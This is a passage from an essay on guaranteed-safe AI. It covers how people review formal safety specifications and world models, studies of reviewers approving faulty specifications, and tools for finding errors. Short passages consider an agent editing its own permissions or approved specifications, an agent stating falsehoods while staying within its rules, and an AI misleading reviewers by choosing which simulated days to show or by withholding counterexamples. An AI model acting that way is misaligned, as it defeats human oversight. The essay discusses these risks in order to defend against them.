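Engineers can leave the times when cars arrive open in a world model, but leaving human reactions open doesn't help much with a chatbot. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, then any message might lead to harm, and no chatbot could pass a safety check.

The commenter's objection therefore holds for general-purpose assistants, and Ammann largely agrees. In the same post, she wrote that guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considered it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. They still disagree about how much valuable work is left, and neither offered an estimate.

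### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue more generally that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete.

A counting argument makes something like this plausible. Suppose people have yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 borderline cases, and the verdicts follow no general rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of verdicts, and a text much shorter than 1,000 bits can describe only a tiny fraction of them. Real verdicts follow rules to some extent, so a short text can match many of them. But new cases keep arising, and a fixed text won't always match what people would say about them.

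This doesn't rule out a specification that is complete in the sense used for programs and theorem statements. A specification that rejects every controller is complete because it accepts nothing harmful, but it is useless. The claim is more convincing if it means that no specification can reject all harmful behaviour and accept all harmless behaviour. Engineers can work within that limit if they are willing to reject some harmless behaviour too. The difficulty is to reject enough without making the system useless, and an impossibility result about perfect specifications doesn't show how hard that is.

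Young's claim also concerns ambiguous concepts, so it doesn't apply to a measured limit such as the one on the cable's load. The claim implies that a reviewer's approval of a harm specification never shows that the specification excludes all harm, but precise limits on particular dangers may still be useful.

As a remedy, Young develops a framework for safety limits that physical devices enforce whatever the software does. A fuse on the village cable is one example. It's much easier to review than a neural network and works even if an attacker has taken over the controller. But when it blows, it cuts off the ventilator along with everything else. Whoever installed it still had to judge that a blackout would do less harm than a burnt cable.

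### Narrow rules for agents

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with properties that don't require a definition of harm, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in a certain place or for a limited time. They also point out that a requirement on a whole system can be easier to formalise than one on its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though they can't formally define what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian.

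The same approach suits agents built on language models, which act by calling tools such as email or a payment service. A small program can check each call before it runs and block any that breaks a rule. Engineers can verify that program without proving anything about the language model.

Suppose the network operator uses such an agent to order spare parts for the chargers. A manager might begin with the rule that no payment may exceed £500, but the agent could make eleven payments of £499. A limit of £500 per calendar day would allow £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after. The rule "Payments in any 24-hour period total at most £500" prevents both, but still lets the agent sign a three-year contract at £40 a month. That contract commits the operator to £1,440, although only the first £40 counts towards the limit that day.

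A finance manager could find all of these gaps without knowing how a language model works. The rule's terms are much easier to match to real events than "harm" is, because they refer to events that the payment service records. The manager also has the authority to decide how much of the operator's money the agent may spend.

Tool permissions are harder to review because they interact. It may be reasonable to let the agent read residents' support messages and to let it email approved suppliers. With both permissions, though, it could forward to a supplier a message in which a resident mentions her ventilator. A reviewer would have 45 pairs of tools to check for an agent with 10 tools, and 780 for an agent with 40. The manager could require a person to approve every email the agent writes after reading a support message. That would prevent the leak if the person reads carefully, but it would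 also delay many harmless emails.

The rules must also cover changes to the rules themselves, because an agent that can change its own permissions is not bound by them. Philipp had to stop his coding agents from editing specifications that a person had approved.

Narrow rules don't cover most of the ways an agent could cause harm. An agent could stay within its budget, use only permitted tools and still tell a supplier something false. A proof that it obeys the spending limit would not rule this out.

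### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

A manager can set a spending limit for the operator's own money, but nobody has the same authority over the risk to the woman on the ventilator. ARIA warned from the start that specifications might not adequately reflect input from everyone they affect. It planned processes for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and methods of bargaining between competing aims. Dalrymple later proposed funding two to four teams of social scientists to work on such processes.

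An expert auditor compares a specification with something that already exists, such as a battery or a stated requirement, and can be wrong about it. People who deliberate about acceptable risk are instead deciding what the requirement should be. We can ask whether the right people took part and understood the consequences, but we can't measure an error rate, because no correct answer exists apart from what they decide.

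The model in *Quantifying Harm* separates several decisions that a single threshold such as 10⁻⁴ would combine. It adds up the expected harm to each person, after adjusting for how people weigh small probabilities. It then adds a penalty, α, if the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount, β.

| Part of the model | What the village would have to decide |
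|---|---|
| Default utility | Is everyone entitled to uninterrupted power, or only people with medical equipment? |
| Weighting of probabilities | Should a one-in-a-million risk of death count at face value? |
| Protected groups | Do ventilator users count as a group? Do the residents of one street? |
| Threshold β | How much worse than average may a group fare? |
| Penalty α | How much extra harm would the village accept to avoid singling out a group? |

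Suppose the village has 400 residents. Plan A always cuts off Mill Lane and causes one unit of harm to each of its 20 residents, or 20 units in total. Plan B rotates the cuts and causes 0.06 units to everyone, or 24 in total. If β is 0.5, Plan A incurs the penalty, which adds α to its total. With α = 10, Plan A scores 30 and the village should choose Plan B, but with α = 2, Plan A scores 22 and the village should choose it instead. An engineer can do this calculation but can't tell the residents which α is right, and the residents of Mill Lane will probably prefer a high one.

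Experts still have a part in the deliberation because people often misjudge small risks. Beckers and colleagues note that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which significantly increased deaths. They also observe that people tend to ignore the risk of a fatal accident when driving because it's familiar. An expert can correct a mistaken belief about how likely a blackout is. It's less clear what to do if residents know the probability and still fear a new kind of risk more than a familiar one. The model can represent either attitude, so someone has to decide whether the specification should reflect people's fears or only the probabilities.

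Ammann sets the demanding standard that specifications should come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Reflection matters because residents who approve a formula they don't understand have not endorsed its consequences. But people may reflect carefully and still disagree. If 399 residents accept a slightly higher risk of power cuts in exchange for fully charged cars, and only the woman on the ventilator refuses, she would lose a vote. The village needs to decide in advance whether a majority may impose that risk on her.

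## How well people recognise a wrong specification

After residents decide what risk to accept, someone writes the decision as a formal specification, and a reviewer has to notice any errors in it. Only a handful of experiments have tested how well people do this, mostly with programmers, students and members of the public, and with specifications a few lines long. Even with such short specifications, participants often approved faulty ones, and they were usually about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

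### Programmers judging short assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if some condition is false. At the end of a function, it can serve as a small specification of what the function should return. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. For each short function, participants saw a description of its purpose, code they could assume was right, and one assertion. They decided whether the assertion was correct, and rated how completely it captured the function's behaviour and how confident they were.

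The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not their judgement was right. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed. The researchers found no evidence that experienced developers, or people familiar with writing assertions, were more accurate.

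At these rates, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a specification is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are faulty. Reviewers would approve 665 of the 900 good ones and 51 of the faulty ones, so about 7% of the approved specifications would be faulty, compared with 10% before the review. They would also reject 235 good specifications. Half the assertions in the experiment were faulty, and it's unclear whether reviewers would stay as alert if faults were rarer.

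One function in the experiment returns the items that two lists have in common, in ascending order and without repeats. A model wrote this assertion for it (the names here are changed for readability):

`assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])`

The code on the right goes through the first list and keeps every item that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The correct result is a single 1. But the code keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 appears exactly once in the result. It then rejects the correct result because it doesn't match 1, 1.

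Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the fault, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised it as correct. This was the largest gap in the experiment, but only about 15 people judged each version. For another function, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and 18% recognised the correct one.

"Incorrect" here means unsound, which is to say that the assertion rejects a result the function should return. Incomplete assertions did not count as incorrect, although incompleteness is the more dangerous fault in a safety specification. The correct assertion for this function accepts a program that always returns an empty list, as does the specification that experts labelled "strong" in Lahiri's example, and programmers who approved the assertion got the question right.

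The completeness ratings give some information about how well people notice such gaps. For correct assertions, the ratings correlated at 0.18 with an independent ranking of the assertions by how many bugs each could detect. The ratings therefore accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that ranking, which is far too little for a safety review. Kaufman and Murali nevertheless conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness.

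### How programmers looked for faults

To find out how people reached their judgements, the same researchers asked ten more participants to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The most successful approach was clause comparison, which means looking in the assertion for a counterpart to each condition in the documentation. One participant quickly noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". For four of the five assertions that people had judged most accurately in the main experiment, every think-aloud participant used this approach at least once.

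Clause comparison works less well when each part seems to match but the parts are combined wrongly. The documentation for the function above specifies "sorted unique common elements". The faulty assertion includes `sorted`, `x in second` looks like "common", and `count(x) == 1` looks like "unique". The fault is that the assertion counts items in the result, but the repeats are in the first list. A reviewer of the village's specification could similarly miss an error if "overload" and "outage" were defined correctly but the formula joined them with the wrong connective.

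People also tended to look for counterexamples only after they suspected a fault, so they often didn't test assertions that looked right at first. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example that it would handle wrongly, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an existing suspicion. Intuition was unreliable. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

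### Rules for behaviour over time

A specification for a robot or a power grid has to describe behaviour over time, and engineers often write such rules in temporal logic. In signal temporal logic, G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at some moment in this interval". For the village, with time in minutes, G[0,1440](load ≤ 1000) requires the cable to stay within its limit all day. F[0,480](charged) requires a car to be full at some moment in the first eight hours. If the charger can also draw power from the car, the controller could fill the car at two in the morning, empty it before the owner wakes up, and still satisfy the rule.

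Many researchers say such formulas are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on people (*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*). They then asked 62 adults, including some formal methods researchers, to judge specifications for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each specification limited the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan it allowed would win, whether it allowed a plan that could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. A specification that allows a losing plan is incomplete, so this experiment did test the more dangerous kind of fault.

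Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found a single winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores.

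Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to work through examples. They recruited 55 adults, most of them from the general public, and used a simpler game with two possible answers. A control group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid", and one of these groups also got feedback when a plan broke the specification. The control group scored 62%, the group without feedback 66% and the group with feedback 67%. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance, although both groups that drew plans took about twice as long as the control group.

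The improvement from 45% in the first study to 65% overall in the second is smaller than it looks, because guessing is easier with two answers than with three. If participants knew some of the answers and guessed evenly among the options for the rest, they knew about 18% in the first study and 30% in the second.

The exercise may have failed because three winning plans do not show that every plan wins. People who approved a faulty specification were especially likely to have drawn plans that met it. They had understood enough of the formula to produce good examples, and then generalised from them. One participant more usefully imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to check that the robot would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose training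 involves finding cases that meet the rules but defeat their purpose.

### Explanations in plain language

An obvious remedy is to put a plain-language explanation next to the formal text. Kaufman and Murali tested this in their main experiment by attaching different comments to the same assertions. The comments either matched the assertion exactly or were too strict, too lax or a mixture of both. Some assertions had no comment.

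The researchers had registered in advance that they expected comments to help, but even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Participants did spend longer on assertions with exact comments, 115 seconds compared with 94 for those without.

Comments that left out a condition may have made people's judgements less accurate. For the function that finds common items, one such comment described the result as sorted and drawn from both lists but left out that it had no repeats. With such comments, the odds of a right judgement were 42% lower than with exact comments. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. The evidence for greater confidence is fairly strong, but the loss of accuracy is less certain (p = 0.037) because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons.

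Siu and colleagues replaced the symbols in some of their formulas with English words and laid out the text on indented lines. Participants tended to prefer this version, but neither it nor a third format, a decision tree, measurably improved their scores.

People can therefore be wrong about whether an explanation has helped them. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a system that derives software requirements from regulations and explains them in plain language. After 25 practitioners read the explanations, their average rating of their own understanding of the requirements rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and their confidence in acting on them rose from 2.44 to 3.42. Some said the explanations clarified legal terms such as "undue delay". The practitioners may well have understood more, since a regulation can be obscure in ways that a Python assertion is not, but they rated themselves,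 and in the Python experiment incomplete comments also raised confidence.

A domain expert who can't read formal notation, such as a grid engineer, may read only an AI-written summary of the world model, and so review the summary rather than the model. If the summary states that "the battery can supply 200 kilowatts" but leaves out the condition "when it is above 10°C", the engineer could approve a model they would otherwise have rejected, or reject one they would otherwise have approved.

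### Misreading the notation

Some errors come from the notation itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, which is related to the notation in the robot experiments, and an audience with some knowledge of the logic didn't notice. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows how many answers were wrong.

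| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had used or studied the logic before, and most worked in formal methods. Every group found reading easier than writing, which is encouraging if AI systems write the formulas and people only read them. But a specification contains many formulas. If a reader has a 15% chance of misinterpreting each formula, independently of the others, the chance of reading 20 formulas correctly is about 4%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a typical specification, because the study used questions that had already exposed misunderstandings.

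People often misread "until". In this logic, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 missed this when they translated formulas into English. Suppose a village specification requires the backup controller to stay in charge until the main controller passes its check. A reviewer might approve this as a sensible precaution without noticing that it also requires the main controller to pass eventually.

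The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, the rule "If the cable is overloaded, a charger switches off in the next minute" sounds permanent. But without "always", the formula applies only to the first minute of the day, so the controller may ignore every later overload.

Structured English can reduce such mistakes but doesn't remove them. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes FRET, a tool that lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logic. One user reported that the language was quick to learn, but that novices needed more than intuition to understand its conditions and modes.

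Familiar words may even make people less careful. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and others, in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z reasoned less strictly when a formula referred to real things, because they fell back on everyday assumptions. A grid engineer who reads "if the cable is overloaded, the charger is off" may assume that the charger is on the rest of the time, as chargers normally are. But a controller that never charges a car also satisfies the formula. In the experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

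### From short exercises to world models

The Python functions and grid games were much simpler than a world model of a village. The functions had a few lines each, and the robot specifications in the first study had at most 49 symbols. Kaufman and Murali expect more complex code to make the problem worse. This is plausible, though the researchers in both robot studies found no significant effect of complexity within the narrow range they tested.

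Unlike the participants, real reviewers can take days over a specification, consult colleagues and run tests, and they may lose their jobs if they approve a dangerous system. The Python programmers received a $12 gift card and took about two minutes per question. More time may help, but Hurley and colleagues found no clear gain when people spent twice as long. The mathematicians who formalised theorems from the *Annals* had ten months and still missed mistakes.

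Adding reviewers helps less if they are all likely to overlook the same fault. If three people each independently miss half of all faults, all three will miss a given fault about 13% of the time. But 90% of programmers missed the fault in the common-items assertion, so three programmers working separately would all miss it about 73% of the time.

The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often safety reviewers will make mistakes. The tendency to approve faulty text is more likely to carry over to safety review, because it appeared with two notations and with both unsound and incomplete specifications. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. High confidence is likely to carry over for the same reason, so an approval process shouldn't treat a reviewer's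 certainty as evidence that a specification is right.

These experiments hardly test domain knowledge. The researchers supplied the purpose of each function or the rules of each game, so participants didn't need to find out what anyone wanted or how the world worked. The Python programmers could check an assertion against a description and working code, whereas a grid engineer has to check a world model against the grid itself. The engineer may be better than a programmer at spotting implausible figures but worse at spotting wrong quantifiers.

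Translating symbols into words addresses only part of the first problem. The people who read the robot specifications in English still had to work out every plan that the rules allowed, and they did no better than those who read formulas. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what a rule implies, which a domain expert would also have to do.

No published experiment appears to have tested grid engineers, clinicians or safety engineers on flawed models of systems they know. Hurley and colleagues thought people familiar with the task domain would have been more useful participants than the novices they tested. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned comparison of how well software engineers and language models read five specifications, including rules for a network router, in two notations. The experiment should give better evidence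 about notation, but its human participants will be engineers who are new to both systems, and it has not yet collected any data.

A more informative experiment would plant different kinds of fault in a model of a real grid. One version could limit the average load instead of the load at every moment, another could give an aged battery its original capacity, and a third could leave out the solar panels that disconnect when the voltage drops. If grid engineers missed only the first fault, they would need help with the notation. If they also missed the third, clearer notation would not be enough.

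## Tools that help reviewers, and what they leave to people

When the Python programmers thought aloud, they mostly looked for a counterexample only after they had begun to suspect a fault, but a computer can look for one every time. Most tools for reviewers rely on this. They work out something that a specification allows or forbids, and a person decides whether it is acceptable.

### Altering correct outputs

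Engineers have long used mutation testing to judge software tests. They put small faults into a program and count how many the tests catch. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) applies the idea to specifications, without needing a program. The method checks that a specification accepts an input paired with its correct output, then alters the output and checks whether the specification rejects the altered pair.

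He tried this on GPT-4's specification for finding the items two lists share. Experts had labelled this specification "strong". It requires every item in the output to occur in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct output is [4, 5].

| Output | Every item in both lists? | No repeats? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | Accepted, correctly |
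| 6 | No | Yes | Rejected, correctly |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Accepted, wrongly |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Accepted, wrongly |
| Empty list | Yes, as it has no items | Yes | Accepted, wrongly |

The specification scored 0.6, meaning it rejected 60% of the altered outputs. Changing "if" to "if and only if" also requires the output to include every item that appears in both lists, so the specification then rejects an output containing only 4 because 5 is missing.

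Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels, but it exposed at least two more specifications that were labeled "strong" but were incomplete. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program that returned 1,000 for the list 1, 5, 9 would satisfy it. The tool also flagged some specifications because the expected outputs were wrong, as when someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

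An engineer could test the village's specification similarly, by taking an hour in which the cable carries a steady 900 kilowatts and raising the load to 1,050 for one minute. A specification that limits the hourly average would still allow this, because the average rises only to 902.5. The operator, who meant to limit the load at every moment, would object immediately. Mutation testing is therefore good at finding errors of translation. It can also expose a bad choice, if an alteration leaves a car uncharged and somebody objects. But it can't reveal that the meter is on the wrong side of the battery, because it uses only the numbers and doesn't involve inspecting the cable.

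The score also depends on which alterations the tool tries. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses faulty programs generated by fixed rules and by language models. Without the programs from language models, one AI system's completeness score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 for the same specifications. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), even an empty specification scored 0.09, because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated fact about one altered program. Reviewers can use such scores to rank specifications, but not to identify what to fix.

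Many tasks also have several correct outputs, and *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that altering one correct output may produce another. If the controller charges a car at 2 a.m. instead of 1 a.m., the village loses nothing, and a good specification should accept the change. Somebody therefore has to look at the accepted alterations before treating a low score as a fault in the specification.

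### Altering the program

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) alters the program instead and runs the proof again. In its version of the common-items task, deleting one block of code makes the program always return an empty list, and the proof still succeeds. Of 118,458 altered versions of 794 Dafny programs, 30,459 (about a quarter) still passed verification.

One person spent eight hours on a sample of 284 of these survivors. Of these, 77 exposed real weaknesses, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained undecided. All 77 came from just five specifications. One of these was for adding an item to a search tree, a structure that keeps items in order. It required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require the new item to be in it.

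Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Reviewers therefore don't have to examine alternative programs that always give the same outputs.

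One specification concerned a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. It required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answers 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program answers 462. A reviewer can run both programs on this input and see the difference without trusting the tool that found it.

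In one benchmark, 19 of the 185 specifications (about 10%) that people had labelled strong turned out to be weak. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the people had judged whether each specification captured the task, and some tasks may have more than one right answer. Still, the result is further evidence that experts approve some incomplete specifications, even for very short programs.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a strong specification can still be wrong. For example, a specification that requires exactly twice the right answer allows only one output, and that output is wrong. Weak specifications are also often desirable for controllers. If switching off any eight of the village's chargers protects the cable, a specification that allowed only one particular set of eight would be needlessly strict. The tool can show that two controllers behave differently under the same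 specification, but residents have to say whether they mind the difference.

### Questions where readings differ

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, chooses questions for the user by comparing candidate programs. A language model writes several candidates for a request, and some tests. The tool runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The user says whether the test should pass, and the tool discards the candidates whose results don't match the answer. If a test divides ten candidates into two groups of five, either answer removes half of them.

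One request was for a function that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore. Some candidate functions accepted "aa_bb_cc" and others didn't, so TiCoder could ask whether the function should accept it. In the village, one candidate specification might require each car to be full at some moment before eight in the morning, and another might require it to be full *at* eight. A tool could ask a resident whether a car may be full at two and half empty at eight, and the resident can answer without reading either formula.

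Such questions address choice as well as translation, because they make people decide what they had left vague. They only cover points on which the candidates differ, so if every candidate ignores the woman on the ventilator, no question will be about her.

Lahiri reports that professional developers evaluated AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder. The original study, by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had 15 participants and lists nine of them as working in academia. Each did three short Python tasks, one with each version of an assistant, and had to find the correct program among AI-written candidates:

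| Version | What participants did first | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 40% |
| Pass or fail | Said whether each of two tests should pass | 84% |
| Output | Gave the expected result for each of two tests | 64% |

The difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the difference between 40% and 64% was not. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder. Some of the improvement is automatic, because people who judged the tests correctly chose from three or four programs, while the control group chose from five. But the shorter list is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since random choice would succeed 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three.

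This is promising, but each figure rests on about 15 judgements, and people were choosing code rather than approving a specification. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone agreed when the assistant proposed 0, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A mistaken answer makes the tool discard every correct program.

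### Translation back into plain language

A language model can also translate a specification back into English, so people can compare the translation with what they asked for. *claimcheck* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 finding that Codex, an early model, was far more reliable at turning formal mathematics into English than the reverse.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a way to automate the comparison. A model turns the English into a formula, the formula back into English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Suppose the operator writes "the load must never exceed 1,000 kilowatts" and the model produces a formula that limits only the hourly average. If the translation back into English restores the word "never", the second formula will limit the load at every moment,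 and the solver will report a mismatch.

But suppose the operator writes "at most 1,000 kilowatts in any hour". The model interprets this as a limit on the average and translates its formula back into English as "the average load in any hour is at most 1,000 kilowatts". Both formulas then limit the average, so the check passes even if the operator meant a limit on the load at every moment. The paper therefore treats agreement between the formulas as necessary but not sufficient. An operator who reads the English might notice the word "average", but a summary that leaves out a condition can also make readers more confident.

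The round trip checks only whether the translation is faithful to the original text, so it can't show that people asked for the wrong thing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested 64 safety requirements for haemodialysis machines this way, and all 64 passed. Yet the system's solver found latent defects when it analysed the requirements themselves.

The round trip also may not be the best check on translation. According to *claimcheck*, a 2025 comparison on hand-labelled Lean statements gave the round trip an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for the alternative. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

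### Simulated days and counterexamples

A grid engineer who can't read the world model W can still look at days simulated by W, shown as a graph of the load on the cable and a list of which cars were fully charged by morning. If the simulated battery delivers the same power in January as in July, the engineer may realise that W leaves out temperature. Simulated days can therefore help with modelling, which the methods above barely address. They also show what the safety specification S allows, since a tool can be set to display only days that satisfy S.

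Random samples are a poor way to find rare problems. If 1 in 1,000 of the days that satisfy S leaves a car empty at eight, 20 random days have about a 2% chance of including one. The engineer would need about 3,000 days for a 95% chance. A solver can search directly for such a day, but a person first has to think of checking for empty cars.

A less demanding method is to search for a controller that satisfies S but performs as badly as possible on some other measure, such as battery wear or the number of short power cuts. The participant who imagined that the robot wanted to get caught did this mentally.

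Given two candidate formulas, a tool can look for a sequence of events that satisfies one and violates the other. *claimcheck* describes ARTEMIS and nl2spec, temporal logic systems that show users such sequences or translations of parts of a formula to accept or reject. Their developers report how well each system works as a whole, so it's hard to tell how much these displays contribute.

ARIA is funding work on interaction of this kind. In her thesis for the programme, Ammann asks for tools that let people and AI systems write models together, moving between text and diagrams, and that help stakeholders express goals they know only tacitly or that several parties hold between them. For auditing, she wants tools that bring out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These are aims, not results. Bringing out hidden assumptions is probably the hardest, because a simulator can't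 show anything that W excludes. If W has no appliances that restart together after a power cut, the engineer won't see the resulting surge in any simulated day.

### Monitoring the model while the system runs

The missing surge may occur in the real village. Ammann's list also includes run-time monitoring, which compares incoming data with W, as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. If chargers in W switch off within two seconds of a command, the monitor can check how long each real charger takes. It may detect one that takes five seconds on a mild night in June, months before the delay could overload the cable.

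If W sets a firm limit, such as 400 kilowatts of household demand, one accurate reading above it is enough to prove W wrong. If W gives only probabilities, the monitor has to compare how often an event happens with how often W predicts it. For example, if W assigns a 1% chance to demand above 350 kilowatts on any evening, it predicts about one such evening every three months. Ten in one month would be strong evidence against W.

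Some assumptions matter only during an emergency. Suppose W includes the false assumption that the solar panels stay connected when the voltage drops. The monitor can't detect the error until the voltage drops, and the backup controller may then have only seconds to act. Simulating the drop beforehand wouldn't reveal the error, because the simulated panels would behave as they do in W. Engineers would need to test real panels.

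After an alarm, somebody has to decide what it means. A reading of 410 kilowatts could come from a faulty meter or from a real rise in demand. The engineer could raise the limit in W to 420 kilowatts, which reduces the number of chargers that can safely run at once from 85 to 82, ignoring the battery and solar panels. If the engineer raises it just enough to stop each alarm, W will fit past readings, but there may no longer be a good reason to trust the limit. Monitoring covers only modelling, so a specification that mistakenly limits the hourly average causes no alarm as long as W is accurate.

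### AI critics and rival specifications

A language model can also act as a critic by writing a rival specification from the same request. If a solver finds that the two differ, a reviewer knows where to look. If they agree, both could still be wrong.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, explain why that conclusion is risky. One of their tasks was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct, while eight others made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list. Taking the most common answer would therefore mean accepting the mistake. They add that different models also tend to make the same errors.

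On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they tested several ways of accepting a specification without human help. The models produced at least one correct specification, as judged by tests, for only about 13% of the problems. Yet the round trip accepted specifications for 52% of the problems and voting did so for 49%, so both methods must have accepted many wrong ones.

Dai and colleagues reduce the overlap by making the model write the specification in two artificial languages with different structures. Their method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. It accepted specifications for about 9% of the problems. With GPT-5.4 mini, about half of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28% for voting and 11% for the round trip. This is an improvement, but the error rate is still too high for a safety reviewer to rely on the method.

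Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried rival specifications outside software. He had two AI agents independently formalise the numerical conditions for joining a clinical trial, such as age limits, from 96 documents. When the same model played both roles, the agents agreed on 59% of the documents that he could evaluate. One agent was told to be literal and the other to interpret clinical intent, which may explain part of the disagreement. In an earlier version, both agents received the same list of extracted facts and their work matched in 50 of 52 cases, but both would probably have copied any error in the list, such as a wrong age limit.

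Mutation testing wouldn't necessarily catch such an error, because a specification that strictly enforces the wrong age limit can still reject every altered version of itself. All 54 specifications that the two copies of the model agreed on passed Maji's mutation tests, but he had no human labels to show whether they were right.

Disagreement between specifications is more useful than agreement because it gives people a specific question to answer. Dai and colleagues describe a task that asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The task doesn't mention empty words. In one of their two languages, eight of ten specifications gave the answer no for an empty word, and in the other all ten gave yes. More computing can't settle this, because both answers are reasonable and the task description supports neither. The person who wrote the request has to choose,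 just as the village has to decide whether a car that was full at two counts as charged.

An AI system can also influence that person by choosing what to show. Suppose it has simulated 200 days and residents would object to ten of them. If it shows them five good days, every graph is accurate but the residents still get a false impression. If the five days are picked at random, the residents have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one bad day, and with 60 random days the chance rises to about 97%. TiCoder chooses tests by a fixed rule, which gives the model less freedom, although the model still writes the candidate tests.

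Anyone can run the two programs in a certificate like the one for the ladder, so an AI can't invent a counterexample, but it can still withhold a real one. Ammann wants tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed, which would be valuable when AI agents produce more than anyone can read. But if the AI that wrote the specification also chooses what reviewers look at, they may never see the part it misunderstood. Reviewers can reduce this risk by choosing some of the cases themselves and by using an AI critic that hasn't seen the first AI's notes. If neither AI brings up the ventilator, reviewers will still have to think of it themselves.

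## The argument that expert review cannot scale

One village can hold a meeting about its ventilator, but a country that runs millions of AI systems can't hold a meeting about each specification. Critics and supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have both made parts of the case that expert review would fail at that scale. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A guarantee is worth no more than the specification and world model behind it.
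2. Only people can say whether these match what people want.
3. The work of reviewing a specification grows faster than its length, because its clauses interact.
4. AI produces specifications faster than experts can read them.
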